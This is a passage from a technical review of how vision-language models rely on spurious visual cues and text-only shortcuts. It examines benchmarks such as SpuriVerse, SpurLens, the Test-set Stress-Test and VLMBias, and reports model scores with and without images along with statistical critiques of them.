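| Visual resemblance | Taking a mannequin to be a real person |
| Spatial relationships | Taking one person to be kicking another because their legs are close together |

Visual predominance accounts for 46 of the cases (37.1%) and object co-occurrence for 41 (33.1%). Only two involve spatial relationships, and the other three categories account for the remaining 35.

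The ski poles and the lake are the same kind of cue as the umbrella in the earlier example. The mannequin and the scarf fit less well. Mannequins look like people, so a model could mistake one for the other without having learned which things tend to appear together.

Visual predominance is a less obvious shortcut, because a jumping figure doesn't go with any particular answer. But most questions about a photograph concern whatever stands out in it, so a model that always answers about the most prominent thing will usually be right, though it will be wrong when the question is about something in the corner. This habit fits the finding of Hermann and colleagues that networks over-rely on the larger of two shapes.

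Yang and colleagues also compared some of the models by category. Accuracy tended to exceed 50% on visual resemblance and spatial relationships but was below 50% for all of these models in the other four categories. The low overall scores therefore don't come mainly from lookalikes such as the mannequin.

### How fifteen models scored

The researchers tested fifteen models on the anchors, on the generated pictures with the cue, and on 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks. A mix of 78 two-option and 46 four-option questions would give the chance level of 40.7%.

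| Model | Anchors | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8% | 40.2% | 78.0% |
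| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1% | 35.9% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |

All fifteen models score below chance on the anchors, and eight also score below chance on the generated pictures. On ordinary questions, the models score between 68% and 85%. The newest models in the table, o3 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025, so the scores don't cover later models.

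The order of the models on the anchors means little. With 124 questions, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about eight points in either direction. Even the best score, 35.0%, is too close to 40.7% to rule out guessing, although GPT-4o's 17.3% is clearly lower. (The paper's text credits other models with the 35.0%, but its table gives that score to Qwen2.5-VL-7B.)

The figures above come from the final version of Yang and colleagues' paper, published at NeurIPS in 2025. Between the first version, from June 2025, and the final one, Llama-3.2-11B's score on the anchors fell from 37.9% to 25.3%, LLaVA-1.6's rose from 15.3% to 29.7%, and GPT-4o's rose only from 15.3% to 17.3%. The final version adds a spread to each score, probably from repeated runs. But its separate comparison of prompts gives Llama-3.2-11B 35.5% on the anchors with the ordinary prompt. A ten-point gap between two models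 may therefore reflect only how someone ran the test. The project page still lists a best score of 37.1%, Qwen-VL-Max's result in the first version. In both versions, every model scores below chance on the anchors and far above it on ordinary questions.

### What the selection builds into the scores

Every anchor is a question that GPT-4o had already got wrong, so it would score 0% if it repeated its earlier answers. Its 17.3% therefore measures how often its answers change between runs, and is almost no evidence of how well it resists cues. The selection also lowers the other fourteen models' scores, though by less, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Those mistakes could come from a shared shortcut, an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key, although the human review should have removed most of the ambiguous questions and wrong keys. GPT-4o ranks third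 on the generated images, which were not individually selected for its failures.

The ordinary questions are a poor comparison for the same reason. GPT-4o answered about 80% of the original 55,911 correctly, so a random sample is mostly questions it can answer, while every anchor is a question it failed. The sample matches the anchors in its mix of source benchmarks but not in difficulty or in what the questions are about. Yang and colleagues conclude from the gap that "the difficulty is attributable to the presence of the spurious attribute", but the gap isn't enough to show that. The ten pictures of each scene without the cue would be a much better comparison, but they aren't in the main results.

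#### How many cues could pass by luck

With ten pictures in each group, a threshold of 30 points is a difference of three pictures. Suppose that a cue has no effect and that a model answers correctly half the time with or without it. Let X be the number of correct answers without the cue and Y the number with it. Then X + (10 − Y) behaves like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, and

$$P(X - Y \ge 3) = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(20, \tfrac12) \ge 13\big) = \frac{137{,}980}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 13.2\%$$

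A cue has to pass with only one of three models, so the chance of passing rises to 1 − (1 − 0.132)³, or about 34.5%, if their errors are independent. The chance is lower if the models tend to fail on the same pictures. It also depends on the question's difficulty. At a true accuracy of 90% in both groups, a useless cue passes with one model 3% of the time and with at least one of three about 9% of the time.

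With a 34.5% chance of passing by luck, about 67 of the 194 candidates would have passed even if none of the cues had any effect. Since 124 passed, luck alone can't explain the benchmark. Under these assumptions, the worst case is that every real cue passed. About 87 candidates would then be real and 107 would have no effect, and the 37 of those that passed by luck would make up about 30% of SpuriVerse. That share is smaller if some real cues failed the test, which is likely with so few pictures.

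Luck also affects the scores, because the same pictures were used to select the cases and later to test the models. A model that is right half the time with or without the cue has an expected accuracy of only 32% on the cue pictures in cases where it happens to pass the threshold. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the three models used for selection, may show some of this effect. It scores four points higher than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on ordinary questions but five points lower on the cue pictures. Testing on ten new pictures per case would have avoided the problem.

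This effect does not apply to the twelve models not used in the selection, but they still average 37.7% on the cue pictures, which is below chance.

#### The pictures and the answer options

While annotators were still editing the descriptions used to make the pictures, their software let them see how models answered one picture from each group. An annotator who noticed that a cue wasn't misleading the models could revise the scene until it did, perhaps without meaning to bias the test.

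The other problem is that the two groups of pictures can differ in more than the cue. Stable Diffusion generated each picture from text instead of editing the cue into or out of an existing one. It was also trained on captioned web images, so it may have some of the same associations as the models under test. If the word "umbrella" in a description makes it draw a slightly greyer sky, the sunlight is harder to see in the pictures with umbrellas, and a model that does worse on them might be responding to the light. The human check would catch a picture that showed rain but could easily miss one with slightly weaker sun. This is only a possibility, and Yang and colleagues don't test for it.

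Ye and colleagues found a simpler flaw, which is that option B is the correct answer to more than 60% of the questions in SpuriVerse. A rule that always answers B would beat every model in the table on both the anchors and the cue pictures. In December 2025, Ye and colleagues shuffled the options and retested three models on about 1,200 of the questions. Llama-3.2-11B scored 39.8%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 37.5% and Gemma3-12B 33.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had been 12 points ahead of Llama-3.2-11B in Yang and colleagues' results for the cue pictures, but was now two points behind. Ye and colleagues also changed the method by taking a majority vote over eleven answers, but the models clearly still score low without the original order of the options.

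Many of the two-option questions may ask for "yes" (A) or "no" (B), which would explain the imbalance. A cue like scaffolding suggests that something is going on when it isn't, so the correct answer is "no" even though the cue points to "yes". A model biased toward "yes" would then do badly on the anchors whether or not the scaffolding affected its answer. The paired pictures control for this bias, because it would lower the model's score just as much when the scaffolding was missing.

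#### What the pairs establish

The pairs are the strongest part of SpuriVerse. For most of the 124 cases, the difference between the two groups is larger than chance would produce, so at least one model could recognise the core feature and did so less often when the cue was present. People also reviewed every proposed cue and the generated pictures. But the pairs don't show that every cue misleads all fifteen models. A case could qualify because of Qwen-VL-Max alone, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet might fail it for some unrelated reason.

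Some independent evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who had annotators read step-by-step answers to 30 SpuriVerse questions from a VLM given the image and question directly. The reasoning relied on the spurious cue in 17 of the 30 answers. The sample is small, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Still, the result suggests that the cues matter in many cases but not all.

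Yang and colleagues discuss two sources of bias in an appendix. They used only GPT-4o in the early steps, which may limit the benchmark to associations close to that model's training data, and only two members of the team did the annotation. They suggest that the final test with three models reduces the first problem, but that test can only remove cues that don't work. The benchmark would still miss a cue that misleads Gemini and not GPT-4o, because such a cue would never have produced a GPT-4o mistake. They also point out that multiple-choice questions can hide a shortcut when the answer it suggests isn't among the options. Free-form answers would reveal more of these shortcuts, but a person or another model would have to judge them. They warn against treating a good score on SpuriVerse as proof that a model has no shortcuts.

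### Asking a model which feature matters

MM-SpuBench, a 2024 benchmark, is the closest earlier work. It covers nine types of cue: background, texture and noise, co-occurring objects, relative size, colour, orientation, lighting and shadows, perspective, and shape. According to Yang and colleagues, the model must choose which of four features best identifies an object in the image, where one is a core feature and three are spurious. For a cork lying next to a wine bottle, the core feature might be its porous surface, and the spurious ones might include the glass beside it.

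Yang and colleagues object that the feature a model chooses may not be the one it uses to identify the object. It might choose a spurious feature and still use the core one, but the reverse is at least as likely. For example, a language model can learn from text that corks are porous and choose that option, then mistake a cork for a wine bottle because of its surroundings. MM-SpuBench therefore tests in part whether a model can describe good evidence, and a high score only weakly suggests that the model uses such evidence itself. SpuriVerse avoids this problem by asking an ordinary question about the picture and changing the cue.

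MM-SpuBench does have scores for more recent models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 73.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 60.1% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, where chance is 25%. By cue type, Qwen3.5-9B's scores range from 42.0% on colour to 72.4% on relative size.

These numbers are hard to compare with earlier ones. LLaVA-1.6-7B scores 59.7% in the same paper, but a LLaVA-1.6 model of that size scored about 33% when the benchmark came out. Relative size was GPT-4o's worst category in 2024 but is the best for all three models in the 2026 paper. This reversal suggests a difference in the questions or scoring more than a change in what models find difficult, so these results are not good evidence of which of the nine cues misleads models most.

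### Finding cues without people

SpuriVerse needed annotators for every candidate, and it contains only cues that had already caused a mistake. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search and starts from the object. For a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with one, such as a road. Further prompts remove anything that is part of the object or hard to detect. A separate object detector, OWLv2, then searches a large set of photographs for each remaining thing and ranks the photographs by its confidence that the thing is present. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and ask the VLM, in three different wordings, whether it sees a fire hydrant.

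They do this once with photographs that contain the object and once with photographs that don't, which gives two measures:

$$\text{recognition gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue})$$

$$\text{hallucination gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, no cue})$$

Llama-3.2-11B recognises 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there is no hydrant, it reports one seven times as often in a street scene as in a random picture. A model that recognised hydrants perfectly would show no gap in either comparison, however strongly it associated them with roads. Similarly, a bird feeder makes LLaVA-1.6 report a bird that isn't there.

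The researchers repeated this for all 80 types of object labelled in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but left three types out of the hallucination test because their labels were unreliable. For each object, they kept the cue with the largest gap, then averaged these gaps across objects. A revised version of the paper adds Qwen3.5-9B, a model from February 2026.

| Model | Recognised, with cue | Recognised, without cue | Hallucinated, with cue | Hallucinated, without cue |
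|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models miss more objects when the usual surroundings are absent, and report far more objects that aren't there when those surroundings are present. Qwen3.5-9B has the smallest gaps here, but not on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where its hallucination rate is 18.8% with the cue, the highest of the five, and 1.9% without it. SpurLens aims to find strong cues reliably but doesn't guarantee finding the strongest one for each model, and Hosseini and colleagues say its results can't be used to compare models directly.

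Keeping only the largest gap also makes the averages higher than the gap for a typical cue. If no cue had any effect and accuracy were 88% throughout, then with 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, each gap would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points by chance, and the largest of 20 independent gaps would average about 8.6 points. The recognition gaps in the table run from 10.5 to 20.4. Chance probably contributes less than 8.6 points, since many of the candidate cues appear in the same photographs, and Hosseini and colleagues report that their gaps are statistically significant against a random baseline. But for Qwen3.5-9B, a good part of the recognition gap could be due to chance.

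SpurLens uses real photographs, which avoids the problems of generated ones but makes it harder to isolate the effect of a missing cue. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller, darker or of an unfamiliar design, so a VLM might miss it for reasons unrelated to the missing street. The detector also makes mistakes, although people agreed with it on 93% of a sample from COCO and 90% of one from ImageNet. SpuriVerse better controls what differs between the two groups of pictures, while SpurLens covers many more objects and uses pictures that weren't made for the test.

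Hosseini and colleagues also tried to remove the object while keeping the rest of the photograph, by deleting the patches that showed it before the image encoder processed them. They then asked again whether the object was there. On COCO, Qwen2-VL-7B still reported it in 35.3% of the pictures with a strong cue and 15.1% of those without one. The difference suggests that the surroundings influenced its answers. Each figure alone is harder to interpret, because the missing patches leave a hole in the shape of the object, and models never see such pictures in training. Even with a black image, Qwen2-VL-7B reported the object 5.5% of the time, while LLaVA-1.6-7B never did.

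How often a cue causes a hallucination depends heavily on the pictures. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* also divides photographs into four groups by whether an object, such as a boat, and its usual companion, such as water, are present. When the cue was present and the object absent, the model reported the object in 56% of cases before any treatment, compared with at most 22% in the SpurLens results. Labelling errors explain only a small part of this difference, since a second detector confirmed that about 92% of the pictures meant to show the cue without the object did so. On the same kind of four-way test, Qwen3.5-9B was right 59.8% of the time overall and 47.5% in its worst group.

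Both SpurLens and SpuriVerse depend on a language model to suggest cues, so they tend to miss any that the model doesn't suggest. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unanticipated associations. It tests the features it finds by using them to predict which images are among the 5% most strongly associated with a query, and reaches an average AUC of 0.93. For the query "person" in one collection of photographs, the top features include "smiling", "white shirt" and "young girl". Prediction alone can't establish that a feature is spurious, though, because it doesn't distinguish a feature like "white shirt", which can appear without a person, from one like "young girl", which can't.

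## How many visual questions can be answered without the image?

SpuriVerse and SpurLens look for misleading cues inside the image. Text shortcuts don't depend on the image, so researchers look for them with a blind test, which measures a model's accuracy without it. Such tests are as old as visual question answering. As Brown and colleagues recount, the team behind VQA, an early benchmark of questions about photographs, published scores for models given only the question. On Visual7W, another early benchmark, models given the question and candidate answers did about as well as models also given the image. Similarly, in natural language inference, a text-only task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, classifiers given only the second sentence do much better than they would by always choosing the most common label.

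### World knowledge and test statistics

A text shortcut can rest on world knowledge, as with the height of a refrigerator, or on patterns in a test's own answers. In VSI-Bench, for example, the answer to over half of the counting questions mentioned earlier is "2". CV-Bench, a benchmark of basic spatial perception, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. This pattern comes from the photographs and object pairs in CV-Bench and would be useless in a different set of photographs.

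If models use world knowledge to answer questions without the image, those with larger language models should do better. Brown and colleagues tested this with three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM. Blind scores on MMMU rose with the size of the language model, and this increase was larger than the gain from adding the images. Blind scores on VSI-Bench stayed flat.

The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model could estimate a dishwasher's size without seeing it. It could have learned the typical size from reading about kitchens or from the test's answers. Neither source helps much with ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

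### Training on the test set

A blind test measures what a model can already answer, so it can miss patterns that a model would pick up from more training on similar questions. Brown and colleagues designed their Test-set Stress-Test to find these. They split a benchmark's questions at random into five parts, or folds, and fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of them. The model then answers the questions in the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question x, this bias score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option y:

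$$s(x) = P_{-k(x)}(y \mid \text{question and options})$$

Here −k(x) means that the model trained on every fold except the one containing x. Numerical answers get partial credit for being close. To separate what the model learned from what it already knew, the researchers subtract its zero-shot score s₀(x), the score of the same model before fine-tuning, and average over all N questions:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[s(x) - s_0(x)\big]$$

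A high s(x) tells the designers which questions to look at, and they can then rewrite, remove or accept them.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2-7B, after Stress-Test | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |
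| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

Training on the other folds produces large gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which both generate their questions from templates. It produces none on MMMU, even though GPT-4o answers more than half of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the image, so GPT-4o's success must come mostly from what it learned before the test. MMStar serves as the control. Its designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image and checked the rest by hand. A plain blind test doesn't distinguish MMStar from the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, because Qwen2-7B scores 24.2 on one and 25.5 on the other, both close to chance. After training on the other folds, the model gains 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

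The smaller gains depend on how the researchers score answers. If they count each MMMU answer as right or wrong instead of averaging probabilities, the MMMU gain is 5.4 points, about the same as for MMStar. The CV-Bench gain varies from about 13 to 18 points between runs. The VSI-Bench result is steadier. Several of its questions are about the same room, so a model could be tested on a room it had already learned about in training. When Brown and colleagues put all the questions about a room in the same fold, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

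The fine-tuned model was trained on most of the test's correct answers, which an ordinary model should never see, so its gain measures how predictable VSI-Bench is. It doesn't show that any published model has exploited that predictability. But a model can learn the same patterns without seeing the test, from training questions built with the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the text. The score with videos alone would have looked like a large advance in spatial perception.

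### Images that never arrived

In ordinary use, an upload can fail without anyone noticing that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when this happens. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, number plates and satellite views, and sent them without the images or any mention that they were missing. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. When asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave visual details to support its answer. Telling the models to rely on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

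Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the usual training loss. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is exactly the information that the image adds to the question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

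H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the image always determines the answer. If the text leaves ten equally likely answers, ignoring the image adds 2.30 units of loss per question. If the text leaves two answers and makes one of them 90% likely, ignoring the image adds only 0.33. The formula quantifies the earlier point about bananas, that training does little to make a model use the image when the text already predicts the answer.

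The usual training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't constrain how a model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the kind of image that normally comes with the question. This part is an assumption about how models generalise, but it fits another of Asadi and colleagues' results. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types, and it reported diseases more often than normal findings. People may well be more likely to publish and discuss medical images that show something wrong.

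#### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six standard benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images. They define the mirage score as accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

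Familiarity with the benchmarks may explain some of that. The instructions named the benchmark each time, and in a separate comparison Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without the images on two medical benchmarks when the instructions named them than when they didn't. Training on those questions, or others from the same source, could explain the difference.

ReXVQA is a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from 100,000 of its public training questions and fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model on them. The model has three billion parameters and was released about nine months before the benchmark. On a held-out test, it outperformed every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than ten percentage points. This shows that the wording and answers of ReXVQA are regular enough for a small model to reach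 a top score without any X-rays. The Stress-Test showed something similar on a smaller scale for VSI-Bench. The scores don't show who is better at reading X-rays, because the model had trained on questions of this kind and the radiologists had not.

#### Guessing and mirages

Benchmark designers often look for text shortcuts by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so, using GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on all three when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 tries.

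Asadi and colleagues infer that a model has two ways of working, a cautious one when told that the image is missing and another that draws on hidden patterns when it answers as if an image were there. The lower scores may have another cause, because the warning also included instructions to rely on the model's own knowledge and to write out a reason for each choice. The comparison covers only one model, and Asadi and colleagues say that they did not identify the internal mechanism. Other researchers have since looked for one in the models' internal activity. Under either explanation, a designer who filters questions by asking a model to guess will keep some that the same model can answer without the image when it isn't warned.

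### How much accuracy is really left

The mirage score overstates how much a model gets from the text, because it counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. Suppose that a model can work out the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, where its chance of being right is c. Its accuracy is then

$$A = k + (1-k)\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{A-c}{1-c}$$

Take a test with four options, so that c is 25%, and a model that scores 65% with the images and 45% without them. The mirage score is 45/65, or 69%. But the model can work out 53.3% of the questions with the images and 26.7% without them, which is exactly half as many. In general, with S for accuracy with images and B for blind accuracy, the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps is

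$$\frac{B-c}{S-c}$$

A model that gets no information from the text would still have a mirage score of 25/65, or 38%, on this test. The score from guessing is higher for yes/no questions, which make up all of VQA-RAD, one of the three medical benchmarks. A model that scores 70% there with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%.

For some of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of their models answered without the image, so the correction can be applied to real scores. Their version of MMMU-Pro has four options per question, and MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, has five.

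| Benchmark and model | With images | Blind | Mirage score | Share of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

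The corrected shares are 11 to 20 points lower than the mirage scores but still substantial. The newer Gemini 3 Pro does better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the images and worse without them.

These counts seem to conflict with some of the paper's general statements. Asadi and colleagues write that blind accuracy exceeded the improvement from adding the images in every case they tested. But for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, blind accuracy is 37.9% and the improvement is 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, the figures are 32.1% and 36.7 points. The same model's mirage scores on these three benchmarks average 50%, so its average over all six could reach 70% only if the other three averaged about 90%. The counts come from the part of the paper on cleaning benchmarks, so they may come from a different run.

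### Answer formats

Multiple-choice options can give an answer away even when the question doesn't. The simplest clue is their order, as with the surplus of correct B answers in SpuriVerse. In an October 2026 test of 3D reasoning, researchers showed models computer-generated objects made of small blocks and asked how many blocks there were. When they asked the same question with five options and deliberately always put the correct one third, the average accuracy of twelve open-weight models rose by 39 points. Without any images, Gemma4-31B scored 100% by choosing the third option every time.

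Shuffling the options fixes that problem, but it doesn't help when wrong options are implausible or worded differently from the right one. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark for VLMs, therefore includes a test that, unlike a blind test, keeps the image and the options but removes the question. A model can then score above chance only if the options themselves, or their fit with the image, point to the answer.

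Free-form questions offer no answer options. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about what people infer from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. A reply counts as correct only if it meets every item on a checklist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. It answered only four questions correctly on all three blind attempts, and most of its correct blind answers were to questions with two possible answers, where a guess is often right. By the measures above, this benchmark has hardly any text shortcuts.

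A free-form question can still have a predictable answer. In the 3D test, three models had to say how many floors of an object were visible. Without the images, all three said "3" every time and were right on 43% of the objects. A reader could not tell from the score alone that the models had no information about the objects.

### Newer open models

Blind scores still differ enormously between benchmarks. In May 2026, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight open-weight models from the InternVL3, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families on nine benchmarks. These are the averages for four of them:

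| Benchmark | Task | With images | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College-level questions in many subjects | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| CLEVR | Questions about simple 3D shapes | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| CountBench | Counting objects in photographs | 78.6% | 9.5% |
| RefCOCO | Describing a marked region of a photograph | 73.5% | 1.6% |

Part of the difference comes from the answer format, because a random guess is much more likely to be right on MMMU than on RefCOCO. But guessing doesn't fully explain the MMMU result, because the models keep 82% of their above-chance accuracy without the images, taking chance as 25%. This is an average, and model families differ. Without the images, Qwen3-VL-8B loses about a fifth of its MMMU accuracy, while InternVL3.5-14B scores very slightly higher than it does with them. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the InternVL3.5 models recall answers from their training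 data, but they don't check whether those data contain MMMU questions.

They also find that larger models depend a little less on the images. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the smallest models lose 73% to 74% of their accuracy without the images and the largest lose 68% to 70%, which is consistent with larger language models having learned more of the answers in training. Advanced mathematics is an extreme case. On the university-level problems in *MathSight* (2026), a Qwen3-VL model given no images outperformed both the versions given images and GPT-5. The images also mattered less as the problems got harder, perhaps because the text of a hard problem usually states most of what the figure shows.

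Questions about everyday perception are harder to answer without the image. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on 960 questions ranged from 57% to 94% with the images and from 49% to 60% without them. GPT-6 Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. The older GPT-4.1 fell less, from 87.0% to 59.6%.

Some headline figures look higher because they combine several models. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models without images and counted a question as answerable if any of them got it right, even by luck. By this measure, 46.1% of their questions were answerable, across ten areas from chest X-rays to documents. On a four-option test, five models guessing independently would score 76% this way. The differences between areas are more informative. Adding the images raised accuracy by only 1.2 points in one area and by 77.3 in another.

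### Using an image that the answer didn't need

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. If the question asks what color a banana is and the picture shows a yellow one, the text and the picture both point to "yellow", so removing the picture won't change the answer whether or not the model was using it. Testing whether it was requires changing the picture while keeping the question the same.

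In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) took yes/no questions about chest X-rays that a model had answered correctly and swapped each X-ray for one from another patient. They did this once with an X-ray for which the correct answer stayed the same and once with an X-ray for which it was reversed. Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64.3% of its correct answers when given no X-ray at all, but the content of the X-ray still affected its answers. It changed 48.4% of them when the correct answer was reversed and 25.7% when it stayed the same. That is a difference of 22.7 points, compared with 100 for a model that read every X-ray correctly.

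Gemma-4-26B behaved quite differently in the blind test, declining to answer any question about whether a finding was present. This difference had more to do with whether the models would answer than with how much they used the image, so blind accuracy made Gemma seem more dependent on the image than it was. In the swap test, it was only somewhat better than Qwen3-VL-32B, changing 53.6% of its correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer and 22.3% when it didn't.

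Two other models did fail the swap test. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, output "yes" for every question it answered. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about the same share of its correct answers whether the new X-ray had the same label (13.6%) or the opposite one (15.0%). Over all 2,548 questions, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 47.9% and Mistral-Small-4-119B scored 46.6%, both below the 55.3% of a medical language model that never received an X-ray and the 52.0% that always answering "no" would score. On the 452 questions in which the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than every VLM that used the images, because it answered "yes" to almost everything.

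Conversely, a score that collapses without the image does not show that a model sees well. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph. Accuracy fell from 94–98% with the image to 50–57% without it, about what guessing would give. However, the "no image" condition was a black picture, according to the paper's supplement. In a version with "unknown" as a third option, four of the models answered "no" to every question about the black picture. That answer is correct for a black picture, and it matched the answer key half of the time because about half of the objects were absent from the original photographs. The result is therefore weak evidence of what these models would assume with no picture at all.

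Blacking out only the top half of each photograph lowered the models' scores by just 5 to 12 points. Lan and colleagues also took photographs that did contain the object and blacked out its exact outline. Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" for 99% of the originals and 94% of the altered versions. When the researchers blacked out a whole rectangle around the object, which also hid its shape, the model still said "yes" for 84%. It was evidently using the picture, since it said "no" when everything was black, but the object's surroundings were often enough for a "yes". A blind test misses this kind of visual shortcut.

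## What do models answer when an image contradicts common knowledge?

A picture of a green banana conflicts with the language prior, so a model's answer about the color shows whether it followed the image or the prior. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built VLMBias, a benchmark of such conflicts. They took subjects that models have learned well, changed one detail, such as giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked the models to count. Pictures made or edited so that one chosen feature differs from what is usual are called counterfactual images.

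### How VLMBias works

The benchmark covers animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. For the animals, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw a normal picture and then add a leg, and they kept one convincing result for each of 23 birds and 68 mammals. They also used image generators for the logos, which they placed on cars and on athletes' shoes. They drew the pictures in the other five domains with code. Each picture comes in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

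The models answer two versions of each counting question, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Neither version names the animal or hints at a number.

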